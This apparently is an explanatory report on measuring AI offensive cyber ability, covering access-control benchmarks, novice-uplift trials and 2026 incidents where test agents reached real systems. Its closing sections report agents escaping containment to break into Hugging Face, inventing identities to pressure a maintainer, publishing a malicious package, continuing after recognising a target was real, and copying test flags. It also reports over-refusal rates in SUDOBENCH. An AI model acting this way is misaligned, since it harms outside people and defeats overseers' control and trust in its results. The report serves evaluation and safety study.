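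For long runs, counting hours makes more sense. If a defender had a 5% chance of detecting and ending the attack in each hour, the attacker would have about a 45% chance of lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time. For GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours, the chance would be about 11%. Two models that both succeeded in every completed run would therefore differ by a factor of four in their chance of avoiding detection. The 5% is invented, and a model might work more slowly and quietly in response to monitoring, but the example shows why testers should publish how long each success took.

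They should also measure how well a model avoids detection, because this ability may not improve along with the others. In Irregular's tests of separate skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. A range without defenders would show the improvement in exploitation but not that evasion had barely improved.

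The 21% is the chance of breaking into one particular organisation. An intruder who doesn't care which company it robs can move on to another after being caught. If ten companies each had the same defences and detected attacks independently, the chance of breaking into at least one of them would be about 90%.

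## Access-control flaws in web applications

An intruder can sometimes reach private data with only an ordinary account on a company's website, because the site lets one user see or change what belongs to another. Security researchers call this broken access control. According to *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, has ranked it as the top risk to web applications since 2021.

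### A customer sees someone else's invoice

Suppose a customer logs in to an online shop and opens an invoice. The shop checks that the customer is logged in, looks up the invoice by its number and displays it. If the shop never checks whose invoice it is, the customer can also see other people's invoices. The login worked, but the shop failed at authorisation, the decision about what a particular user may do.

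*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes an access-control flaw in OpenReview, a site that many machine-learning conferences use for peer review. In November 2025, the flaw exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions to one conference. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

### Why these flaws are hard to score

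Access-control flaws can be hard to recognise because the application appears to work normally. When a shop shows a logged-in customer another customer's invoice, the request is well formed and nothing crashes. Many other flaws are easier to recognise because they break a rule that applies to every program. For example, no website should let a visitor's text alter its database commands. But the code that displays the invoice would be correct in an application where everyone shares invoices, so the test must specify who is entitled to see what.

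Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, state the problem formally. For each request q, let P(q) be the decision the application's owner intends and C(q) the decision the code makes. There are two kinds of error:

- P(q) = deny but C(q) = allow: the application has an access-control flaw.
- P(q) = allow but C(q) = deny: the application turns away a legitimate user.

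A tester can observe C by sending requests. P is often not written down, so someone has to infer it from the code and the application's purpose.

A program can do the scoring once the tester knows P. Liu and colleagues put a unique string in the victim's record and check whether it appears in the reply to the attacker. They inspect the database for unauthorised changes, because these may leave no trace in the reply.

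A web application can give the same reply whether or not the user broke a rule. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a log-management program in which an ordinary user could create an access token, a kind of digital key, in an administrator's name. The program gave the same successful reply when users created tokens for themselves. Detecting the flaw requires comparing the user who made the request with the user named on the token.

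AI agents often misjudge who is allowed to access what. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications after running a demonstration of each one, but human reviewers still found many false alarms. For example, one agent concluded that a user could wrongly access another user's data, when both were entitled to the same data.

Agents can also miss a flaw because the code contains a check that looks right. One business-intelligence product checked whether a user was allowed to delete an access token, but the check always treated the token as the user's own, so it never stopped anyone. A language model that read the code reported no flaw. *Suspected Until Inspected* addresses this problem with FLINT, a detector that lets a model propose flaws but accepts a check as adequate only if a separate program can verify it. On 69 pairs of flawed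 and fixed code, FLINT reported 85.2% of the flawed versions on average, compared with 46.7% for the same model alone.

### Two datasets called BAC-Bench

Two research groups have independently named their datasets of access-control flaws BAC-Bench. One tests whether an AI can find flaws, and the other whether it can repair them.

| | BAC-Bench released with ABSENTIA | BAC-Bench for repair |
|---|---|---|
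| Task | Find the flaw in the source code | Repair the flaw, given a description |
| Flaws | 30 | 46 |
| Applications | 25 | 6 |
| Languages | Python, TypeScript, JavaScript | PHP, Go, Java, Python |
| Condition for credit | Report the flaw in the flawed version and not in the fixed one | Block the attack and keep legitimate use working |
| Best result | 17 of 30 (57%) | 79% |

The 57% and 79% figures measure different abilities on different flaws, so comparing them would not show whether AI is better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

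#### Finding flaws

Duarte and colleagues took their 30 flaws from public advisories published in 2025 or later and paired each flawed version with the version that fixed it. An AI that called every page suspicious would report all 30 flaws, but it would get no credit because it would also report them in the fixed versions.

Their own system, ABSENTIA, first lists an application's routes, the addresses at which it accepts requests, and assigns each one to an agent. The agent works out what the route should guarantee (for example, that only the account holder can see an invoice) and tries to describe a request that would violate the guarantee. It reads the code but never runs the application. The agents used MiniMax-2.5, an open-weight model.

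| System | Reported in the flawed version | Also silent on the fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| ABSENTIA | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| The same model, left to explore | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| CodeQL and Semgrep (conventional scanners) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

ABSENTIA found 17 flaws (95% Wilson interval about 39% to 73%) and the unguided model found 3 (about 3% to 26%), so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. The unguided model used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed turns, and in 24 of the 30 runs it stopped because it treated the job as finished. The applications had a median of 220 routes, so it probably never looked at many of the routes. When the researchers added only the route-by-route procedure, the model found 18 flaws.

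Reading every route also produces many false alarms. ABSENTIA made an average of 77 reports per flawed version, and an AI verifier confirmed 51% of those it sampled. One of the researchers checked a smaller sample without seeing the verifier's answers and confirmed 42%. The unguided model made six reports on average, and the verifier confirmed 74% of them. A company with one security engineer might prefer the six reports, even though it would then miss most of the known flaws.

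The paired score ignores these other reports because a fixed version may still contain undisclosed flaws. The score of 17 out of 30 therefore shows that ABSENTIA can distinguish a particular flaw from its repair, but it doesn't show how much of a reviewer's time ABSENTIA would waste.

Duarte and colleagues tested the eight smallest applications five times each and the larger ones only once. On the eight smallest, ABSENTIA found 68% of the flaws in an average run, 75% in at least one of the five runs and 50% in all five. It gave the same verdict every time on six of the eight applications, so running it again would probably find few of the flaws it missed.

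#### Repairing flaws

The repair study gives the AI a description of the flaw and how an attacker exploits it. The applications include OpenEMR, which stores medical records, and Nextcloud, a file-storage service. A repair counts only if it stops the attack and a legitimate user can still do what they could before.

Liu and colleagues tested eight models and two commercial agents, with three runs per flaw. The agents could explore the whole codebase and revise their work. The models first had to write a repair in one reply, having seen only the files that the official repair changed. The researchers then showed the models error messages when the software couldn't apply a repair, and let them request other files.

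| | Single reply | With both kinds of help | Commercial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.4% | 75.4% | 79.0% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 73.2% | 76.8% (Codex) |
| Average of eight models | 37.7% | 66.0% | – |

GPT-5.5 did twice as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in a single reply, but it no longer led with the help. The software couldn't apply 58% of Claude's single-reply repairs, usually because of formatting mistakes. Much of the gap therefore came from the harness, and the single-reply scores alone exaggerate the difference in how well the models understood access control. Claude Code's small lead over Codex could be due to chance, since Claude Code's three runs ranged from 72% to 85%.

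Most of the flaws date from around 2022, so training-data contamination may have raised the scores. But some of the models' repairs to Apache InLong, a data-integration program, also closed a related flaw that had gone unnoticed for more than three years, so the models didn't simply copy the official repairs.

Across all conditions, 2,735 repairs could be applied and built. Of these, 2,094 blocked the attack, but 169 of those (8%) also broke legitimate use. Without the test of legitimate use, those 169 would have counted as successes.

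Human programmers also write repairs that block legitimate users along with the attack. Two of OpenEMR's official repairs did this. One stopped doctors from writing prescriptions, and the developers corrected it about two months later, after a user complained. The other could stop patients from opening their own appointments, and the developers took almost two years to correct it.

### Blocking the attack is half the test

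A hypothetical test of two guards uses 100 pairs of requests. In each pair, one customer asks for their own invoice and another asks for the same invoice without permission. Guard A blocks every request. Guard B blocks 95 of the unauthorised requests and allows 98 of the authorised ones.

| | Unauthorised requests blocked | Authorised requests allowed | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
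| Guard A | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Guard B | 95% | 98% | 93 to 95 |

Guard A beats Guard B with a perfect score if only attacks are counted, but it also stops every customer from seeing an invoice. Guard B gets at least 93 pairs right, because its five mistakes on unauthorised requests and two on authorised ones can affect at most seven pairs.

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this scoring to test AI assistants that have to decide for themselves whether a request is authorised. The benchmark has 135 pairs of office scenarios. In one pair, the writer of a memo asks the assistant to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The text is identical in both scenarios, but a label shows that the writer is a verified colleague in the first and an unverified outsider in the second. The assistant passes only if it sends the list in the first scenario and doesn't in the second.

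The researchers tested ten models, running each model once per scenario. When they removed the labels and the list of what each user may do, both halves of a pair looked the same to the model. A model that acts with probability a in either half passes a pair with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%. The models passed 5.8% of pairs on average.

With the labels and permissions restored, the models passed 49%. They refused 86% of the unauthorised requests but completed only about 63% of the authorised ones. Some models erred much more in one direction. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorised requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of the unauthorised requests but completed between 33% and 61% of the authorised ones.

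Siu and colleagues also calculated the pass rate with a perfect guard that blocked every unauthorised action. It rose only to 63%, because a guard can't make an assistant complete a task it has declined or failed to finish. A test that scored only attacks would have given this setup 100%.

An attack can also fail because the system is unreliable. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026), which studied websites that people reach through AI agents, found that execution failures affected both attacks and legitimate tasks. It concludes that a lower attack success rate alone is weak evidence that a design is safer.

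### BACGUARD, a test of a defence

*BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) reports both halves for a guard that sits between users and a web application. The guard checks the application's own database to see who is asking and who owns the item, and blocks the request if the two don't match. In Ndebugre's preferred version, fixed rules make most decisions and a language model mainly checks replies for other people's data.

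The main test used VAmPI, a deliberately vulnerable practice application:

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Standard web firewall | 40% | 25% |
| Single AI agent | 83% | 7.9% |
| Several AI agents | 100% | 0.7% |
| Fixed rules with an AI check | 100% | 0% |

The firewall looks for suspicious text in requests, so it's poorly suited to stopping attacks that look like ordinary requests. But its percentages are based on very few cases. The test repeated five attack scenarios 30 times each, so 40% probably means that the firewall stopped two of the five every time. It was also tested on 120 legitimate requests, which suggests four different ones repeated 30 times, with one always blocked. The AI-based guards were tested on 27 legitimate requests per run, so their false-alarm rates come from a different set.

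Ndebugre gives a confidence interval of 98% to 100% for the guard's 100% result, based on 150 attempts, and acknowledges that the interval measures consistency on the same five scenarios. If those scenarios were a sample from a wider class of attacks, five successes out of five would give a Wilson interval of 57% to 100%. The guard also blocked every attack on five other applications. Three of those were real products with known flaws, but each seems to have contributed only one attack scenario.

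In a larger test of false alarms, the guard blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, so the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate extends up to 0.22%. That could still be too high for a busy site. If a site handled a million requests a day, of which 100 were unauthorised, a guard with a 0.22% rate would block about 2,200 legitimate requests, and more than nine in ten of its blocks would be mistakes.

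The true rate may also lie outside the interval, because a script generated the traffic. A script includes only the legitimate uses its writer thought of, and false alarms are most likely in unusual uses. For example, Ndebugre found that a rule allowing access only to owners would block a project member from a task a colleague had shared. He changed the guard to recognise sharing, but other applications may have arrangements that nobody tested. Ndebugre accepts that the guard still needs testing on real traffic, particularly for rare legitimate cases.

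Ndebugre also tried to get past the guard. The first 22 attempts revealed two weaknesses, which he repaired, and none of 180 later variations on known attacks succeeded. This is useful evidence, but he both designed the guard and chose the attacks, and the paper doesn't report a test in which an AI agent looked for its own way around the guard.

### What the results say about attacks

ABSENTIA, the repair study and BACGUARD measure how well AI or software can find, repair or block flaws, not how often an AI attacker would break into an application. ABSENTIA's agent reported possible flaws, but nobody showed that it could exploit them. The agent also had the source code, which an attacker usually lacks unless the software is open source. The models in the repair study already had a description of the attack.

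The results are still relevant to attackers, who also have to find flaws. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse their method for this. Finding 17 out of 30 flaws may be more useful to an attacker, who needs only one that works, than to a developer who wants to find them all.

AnonVul, the benchmark in *Discovery or Memorization?*, comes closer to measuring attacks. Agents started with an ordinary user's access and had to exploit 132 flaws in running applications, including many authorisation flaws. A hidden program recorded whether the agent had achieved the forbidden effect, and the researchers confirmed that the program recorded no success when they ran the same attack on the repaired version.

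Each of six AI systems attempted to exploit every flaw twice, once with the source code and once without, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 61 successes in 264 attempts (23%). It exploited 27% of the flaws when it could read the code and 20% when it couldn't. Together, the six systems exploited 63 of the 132 flaws.

More time and money helped little on a set of difficult flaws, where only 8 of 160 further attempts succeeded. But 20 of those attempts were by GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, and the researchers recorded all 20 as blocked, so the results don't show how well it would do.

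### Door readers and badges

There seems to be no public benchmark of AI-assisted attacks on physical door readers or badges. A search of research preprints found none, but it didn't cover company reports or news. Jones and colleagues point out that even human testers have no standard method for these devices and often improvise, so a benchmark would lack an established human baseline.

A test using copied badges would face the same scoring problem as the invoice, because a copied badge opens the door just as the original does. The tester would have to know who was holding the badge and check that the rightful holder could still get in. Organisations expect these systems to last seven to ten years, so a benchmark that used only new readers would leave out much of the equipment in use.

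## Novices attacking with an AI agent

An AI's score when it works alone doesn't show how much it would help a person with little skill. To measure that, testers need human participants. RAND, an American research organisation, ran such a trial with 2025 chatbots and then tried the same challenges with an AI agent.

### RAND's trial with chatbots

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that UK AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. The researchers randomly gave half of them access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

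On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. But the estimated gains in chain completion were generally not statistically significant.

That doesn't mean the AI gave no help. Suppose 40 novices worked without AI and 30% finished, while 40 worked with it and 48% finished. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

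√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which comes to about 11 points. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from −3 to +39 points, so the AI might have made no difference or might have more than doubled the completion rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size, a trial would need about 110 novices in each group. RAND had 157 participants in total, novices and technical people together.

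Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. When both groups score close to zero, completion rates can't show whether the AI helped, because it may have got people much further without getting them to the end. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seems to have given people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both.

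Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't significant either. They may also be biased, because random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the people in each group who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices to finish, for example, their slow times would count only in the AI group.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much models helped people when safeguards were on.

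### The same challenges with an agent

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, and model usage for all of them cost less than $20. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. People stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

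| | Trial with chatbots | Test with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Three attack chains | The same |
| Attacker | 157 participants, half with AI | Claude Code, prompted by RAND |
| Models | Five or more from 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Comparison group | People without AI | None |
| Result on the harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | All solved |

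The second study used the same tasks as the first, but with better models, an agent instead of a chatbot, and no human participants. RAND could separate some of the effects of these changes by running Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, or by using Opus 4.6 as a chatbot that only gives advice.

The second study is good evidence that AI has made these particular tasks easier, even though it had no comparison group of its own. Participants in the first trial serve as a rough baseline, and the rise from almost no completions to all of them is too large for a different mix of people to explain. The size of the gain is less certain. The challenges were too hard to measure how much 2025 chatbots helped and are now too easy to tell strong agents apart.

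RAND's summary of the results doesn't include the number of attempts, so it supports neither a success rate nor a cost per success.

### Simple prompts and real novices

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges without security expertise. They infer this from how little the prompts contained, as nobody gave the agent to novices and counted how many succeeded.

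The inference is fairly strong, because the less a person contributes to an attack, the less their skill should matter. But the RAND team knew the challenges were solvable and could recognise a stuck process. A novice might think a stuck agent was still working, or give up when it reported a dead end. They might also fail to install the agent. RAND accepts that installation is still daunting for some people, although chatbots can help with that too.

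One novice's results can't show how well novices in general would do with an AI agent. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent framework on five challenges from an Austrian competition. They compared the student's results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges, but ran no significance tests because they had only one participant. The student, who co-wrote the paper, also had about six years' experience of operating computer systems, which many novices lack.

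News reports also don't show how often amateurs succeed. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an amateur who breached 14 companies while AI agents did most of the work. The case shows that such attacks are possible, but nobody knows how many other amateurs tried and failed.

Testers measuring novices as a group first have to decide who counts as one, because someone can know nothing about hacking and still be very good at using AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, a 2026 study of a live competition, recorded both skills for its 41 participants. Twelve had no expertise in the competition's subjects, and five had none in using AI. If a trial recruits only computing students, its novices may get more out of an agent than other beginners would.

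### Why random assignment matters

A test of AI assistance needs a comparison group without AI. If participants choose for themselves which group to join, the groups may differ before the test begins.

In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on the training platform Hack The Box, about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents finished at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Chance alone would rarely produce a 27-point gap between groups of this size. But teams had registered as one kind or the other, and those that had already set up an agent may have been more skilled or determined, which a larger competition wouldn't rule out.

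Reports also differ on which teams benefited most from AI. Help Net Security reports that lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in solve rate, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the largest gains in output among elite teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. The two may be using different measures. A team's rank also depends partly on its use of AI, so it is a poor substitute for a measure of skill taken before the competition.

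Even with random assignment, a study can underestimate AI's effect if people in the comparison group use AI. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 20% to 60%. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it, that group's rate becomes 30%, and the measured gain shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours or share information with one another. Search engines increasingly include AI answers, so a group with ordinary internet access may also get some AI help.

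The comparison shifts over time. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials. The problems it documents include rapid changes in models and participants' growing everyday experience with AI. By the time a five-month trial like RAND's reports its results, the models it tested may already have been replaced.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists what any claim about AI assistance should specify: the people, the tasks, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period. RAND's first trial provides all of these details, but its second doesn't because it didn't assign people to work with or without the agent.

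### Forty people with and without an agent

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a randomised trial with a modern agent. The researchers recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by experience of penetration testing. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other could use no language model. Everyone had eight hours and their own copy of the same network. Outsiders could reach only its outer zone directly.

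The researchers checked every reported finding against the evidence and gave it one to eight points for severity. They also ran the agent once without a person.

| | With AI | Without AI | AI alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Got into the internal networks | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |
| Tested targets outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 people | 2 of 20 people | Yes |

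In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had more findings and a higher score. If AI made no difference, a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 1 time in 2,500. The 95% Wilson intervals for the share of people who got into the internal networks are 43% to 82% with AI and 5% to 36% without. AI clearly helped these people on this network, although the highest score, 158, went to someone without it.

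The participants had some skill, since all 20 who worked without AI gained a foothold in the outer zone. The trial therefore doesn't show what complete beginners could do with the agent.

The result also depends heavily on one weakness. Twelve of the 13 people who got into the internal networks with AI did so through the same financial application. Two of the three who got in without AI went through a gateway that nobody with AI breached. If the financial application had been secure, the AI group's advantage might have been much smaller. The results of 20 people using the same model on the same network are also not fully independent.

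### Who did what

The agent's single run without a person found more flaws than the average assisted participant but never reached the internal networks. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and AI together can get further than either alone. One run is weak evidence for that, because seven of the 20 people with AI also failed to reach those networks. An agent working alone with the same 65% chance of success would fail a single run 35% of the time. Twenty runs of the agent alone would make a much better comparison.

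The researchers counted 1,131 human interventions in the logs, an average of 57 per person. People told the agent what to do next in 48% of these and restricted or stopped what it was doing in 21%. About two-thirds of the interventions left the agent on its existing path.

Persistence made a difference in some runs. One participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but it got into the internal networks after the participant asked it to explore more widely. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. A novice might be more inclined to believe the agent, which is one reason not to assume that RAND's result would hold for everyone who can type a simple prompt.

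Recording each intervention also helps with scoring. The AI group submitted 411 possible findings, of which the experts rejected about 26%, while the other group submitted 139, of which they rejected about 19%. One report described a suspected password flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account.

### Why targets must be reset

In RAND's second study, one model used another model's progress on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues call this a piggy-back attack.

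Changes that an earlier run leaves on the target cause measurement errors in a benchmark. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of completing each step of a three-step attack. On a clean target, each model completes the whole attack 12.5% of the time. If the first model's run has left the first two steps done, the second model's success rate rises to 50%, and the tester may conclude that it is four times as good as the first. Changing the order of the models only changes which one benefits. An earlier run can also make the target harder to attack, for instance by locking an account or crashing a service.

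To keep one run from affecting the next, testers should restore the target from a clean copy before every run and check that the restoration worked. They should also clear anything the harness has saved, such as the scan results that carried over between Erdem's runs. Giving each attacker a separate copy of the target, as Yu and colleagues did, prevents one attacker's changes from affecting another's run.

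Real systems are not reset automatically after an attack, as test targets are, so an intruder may leave behind a new account, a changed setting or a stolen password that still works. A company that repairs the original flaw but misses these remains exposed. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents may exploit such systems faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest, and that overlapping intrusions could make it harder to tell who carried out an attack.

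RAND observed this with one model, so the result doesn't show how often agents would notice or use what an earlier intruder left. A tester could measure this by running the same agent on clean copies of a network and on copies with an incomplete clean-up. The incomplete clean-up would then be a stated part of the threat model instead of an accident.

### Active defenders and help for the defence

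Sperisen and colleagues conclude that tests need active defenders, because agents may soon solve nearly all CTFs and undefended ranges. They acknowledge that such tests cost more and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They also predict that novices will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they can't already. This is plausible for unmonitored systems, but their test offers little evidence about monitored ones.

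They also point out that tests of attack alone leave out what AI gives to defenders. Researchers have already put AI defenders into simulated networks, but measuring the overall effect would require testing each side with and without AI. The attackers' success rates might look like this:

| | Defenders without AI | Defenders with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | 10% | 4% |
| Attackers with AI | 40% | 12% |

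In this invented example, a test that gave AI only to the attackers would show their success rate rising from 10% to 40%. If both sides adopted AI, the rate would rise only to 12%. A small company that had not adopted AI would still face the 40% rate.

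## Test agents that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, four organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during hacking tests. The testers had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Outsiders' safety therefore depended mainly on containment, the measures that keep a test's effects inside its own environment.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

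OpenAI (2026) made the first disclosure on 21 July. The company had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can turn flaws into working attacks. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service. They got past this restriction, took over parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the solutions to the test.

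Dubach cites Hugging Face's figure of about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI found the agents only after a security alert on 19 July and connected them to the intrusion a day later.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) describes earlier warnings the company missed. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted its cyber tests without understanding how far containment had failed.

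OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident.

### The AI Security Institute's test

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its test so they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. It ran seven models 122 times in all on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope.

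In the most serious case, an agent using Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files to persuade them to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent broke out of its sandbox.

The activity began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

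Nine of the 10 runs used Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one used GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the prompt doesn't fully explain it.

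### Anthropic, Meta and a shared supplier

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. All three occurred during capture-the-flag tasks in environments that Irregular operated. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

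| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the systems were real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and entered a security company's systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was a simulation |
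| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and saw different evidence that their targets were real.

The count of three was also too low. Anthropic (2026) later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had missed a set of runs that also had internet access in its first search. In a letter to the company, US Representative Casar wrote that nothing in its response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The record supports that criticism, since Anthropic began looking only after another company's disclosure, and the first two victims it reached hadn't noticed the attacks either.

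Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Most of Anthropic's cyber tests have no internet connection, so the rate of attacks on real companies could be much higher among runs with a working one.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had disclosed the week before and did not involve a sandbox escape. In a letter to Meta, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's containment, its real-time detection and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

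ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular also operated the environment in a separate incident involving OpenAI's models, so these three disclosures shouldn't count as independent evidence of how often test agents reach real systems. The Hugging Face intrusion is a different kind of evidence because the agents had to break out of their test environment.

Other cases may remain unpublished. According to a press report quoted in Willison (2026), Google knew in July that its model had broken into real systems in three tests, but disclosed this only in September, after reporters asked. Google explained that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the target company was real.

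### How a leak spoils the result

Harm to outsiders is reason enough to prevent leaks, but a leak also ruins the measurement. When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company, the run did not show whether the model could break into the fictional one.

OpenAI's version of the ExploitGym scoring program didn't check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so it would have counted copied flags as successes. Most of the agents involved already had the correct flag through cheating, but they had read that the benchmark makes this check, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a proper solution. Those days of intrusion couldn't have improved their scores.

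When agents share what they find, the number of runs also becomes misleading. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of solving a task alone. If any agent that succeeds can pass its solution to the others, all ten succeed whenever at least one does. The expected success rate then rises from 10% to about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), though no agent has become more skilled. The ten runs also amount to a single result, because the agents either all succeed or all fail.

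### The case for internet access

Real intruders use the internet, so an offline test can miss much of what makes them dangerous. It can't measure whether an agent would find a newly published description of a flaw, notice a password exposed online, or use outside services to hide its activity, or how real people would respond to its attempts to deceive them. A government that relied on offline scores might greatly underestimate how dangerous a model is. Security Arsenal's *AI Sandbox Escapes at Irregular* (2026) attributes a similar argument to Irregular, which considers internet access necessary for a realistic test.

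AISI's incident is evidence for this view. The institute had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and it couldn't have seen this on a sealed network with no people.

### The case for containment

The maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive hadn't agreed to take part in a test. The tester may also be unable to undo the damage. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour, but 15 systems ran it in that time. AISI stopped its runs about an hour after the alert, which is fast, but a similar response would have come too late for those 15 systems. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding.

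Testers are also least certain about the newest models. They run the test because they don't yet know what the model can do, so they can't be sure their containment is strong enough for it.

For most purposes, the case for containment is stronger, because testers can supply much of the realism without a live connection. They can put saved copies of tools and technical documents inside the test network. They can also simulate websites and employees, as Irregular does in CyScenarioBench, or recruit volunteers for tests of deception. GPT-6.2 Astra had no internet access on Zero Energy, and its success there was still strong evidence of what it could do. But saved copies contain only what the testers thought to include, so tests that rely on them can't fully measure how an agent would use the open internet.

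A restricted connection is a risky compromise. OpenAI's agents were only supposed to use theirs to install software, but they reached the internet through it.

Clear instructions aren't a substitute for containment. Anthropic thinks its models might not have gone online if the prompts had explained which systems they could attack. But OpenAI (2026), describing its models' part in AISI's test, reports that the prompt identified the networks agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The prompt didn't explain how agents could use the internet, so a fuller one might have worked better. An agent can still ignore an instruction, as Opus 4.7 showed when it continued after recognising that its target was real.

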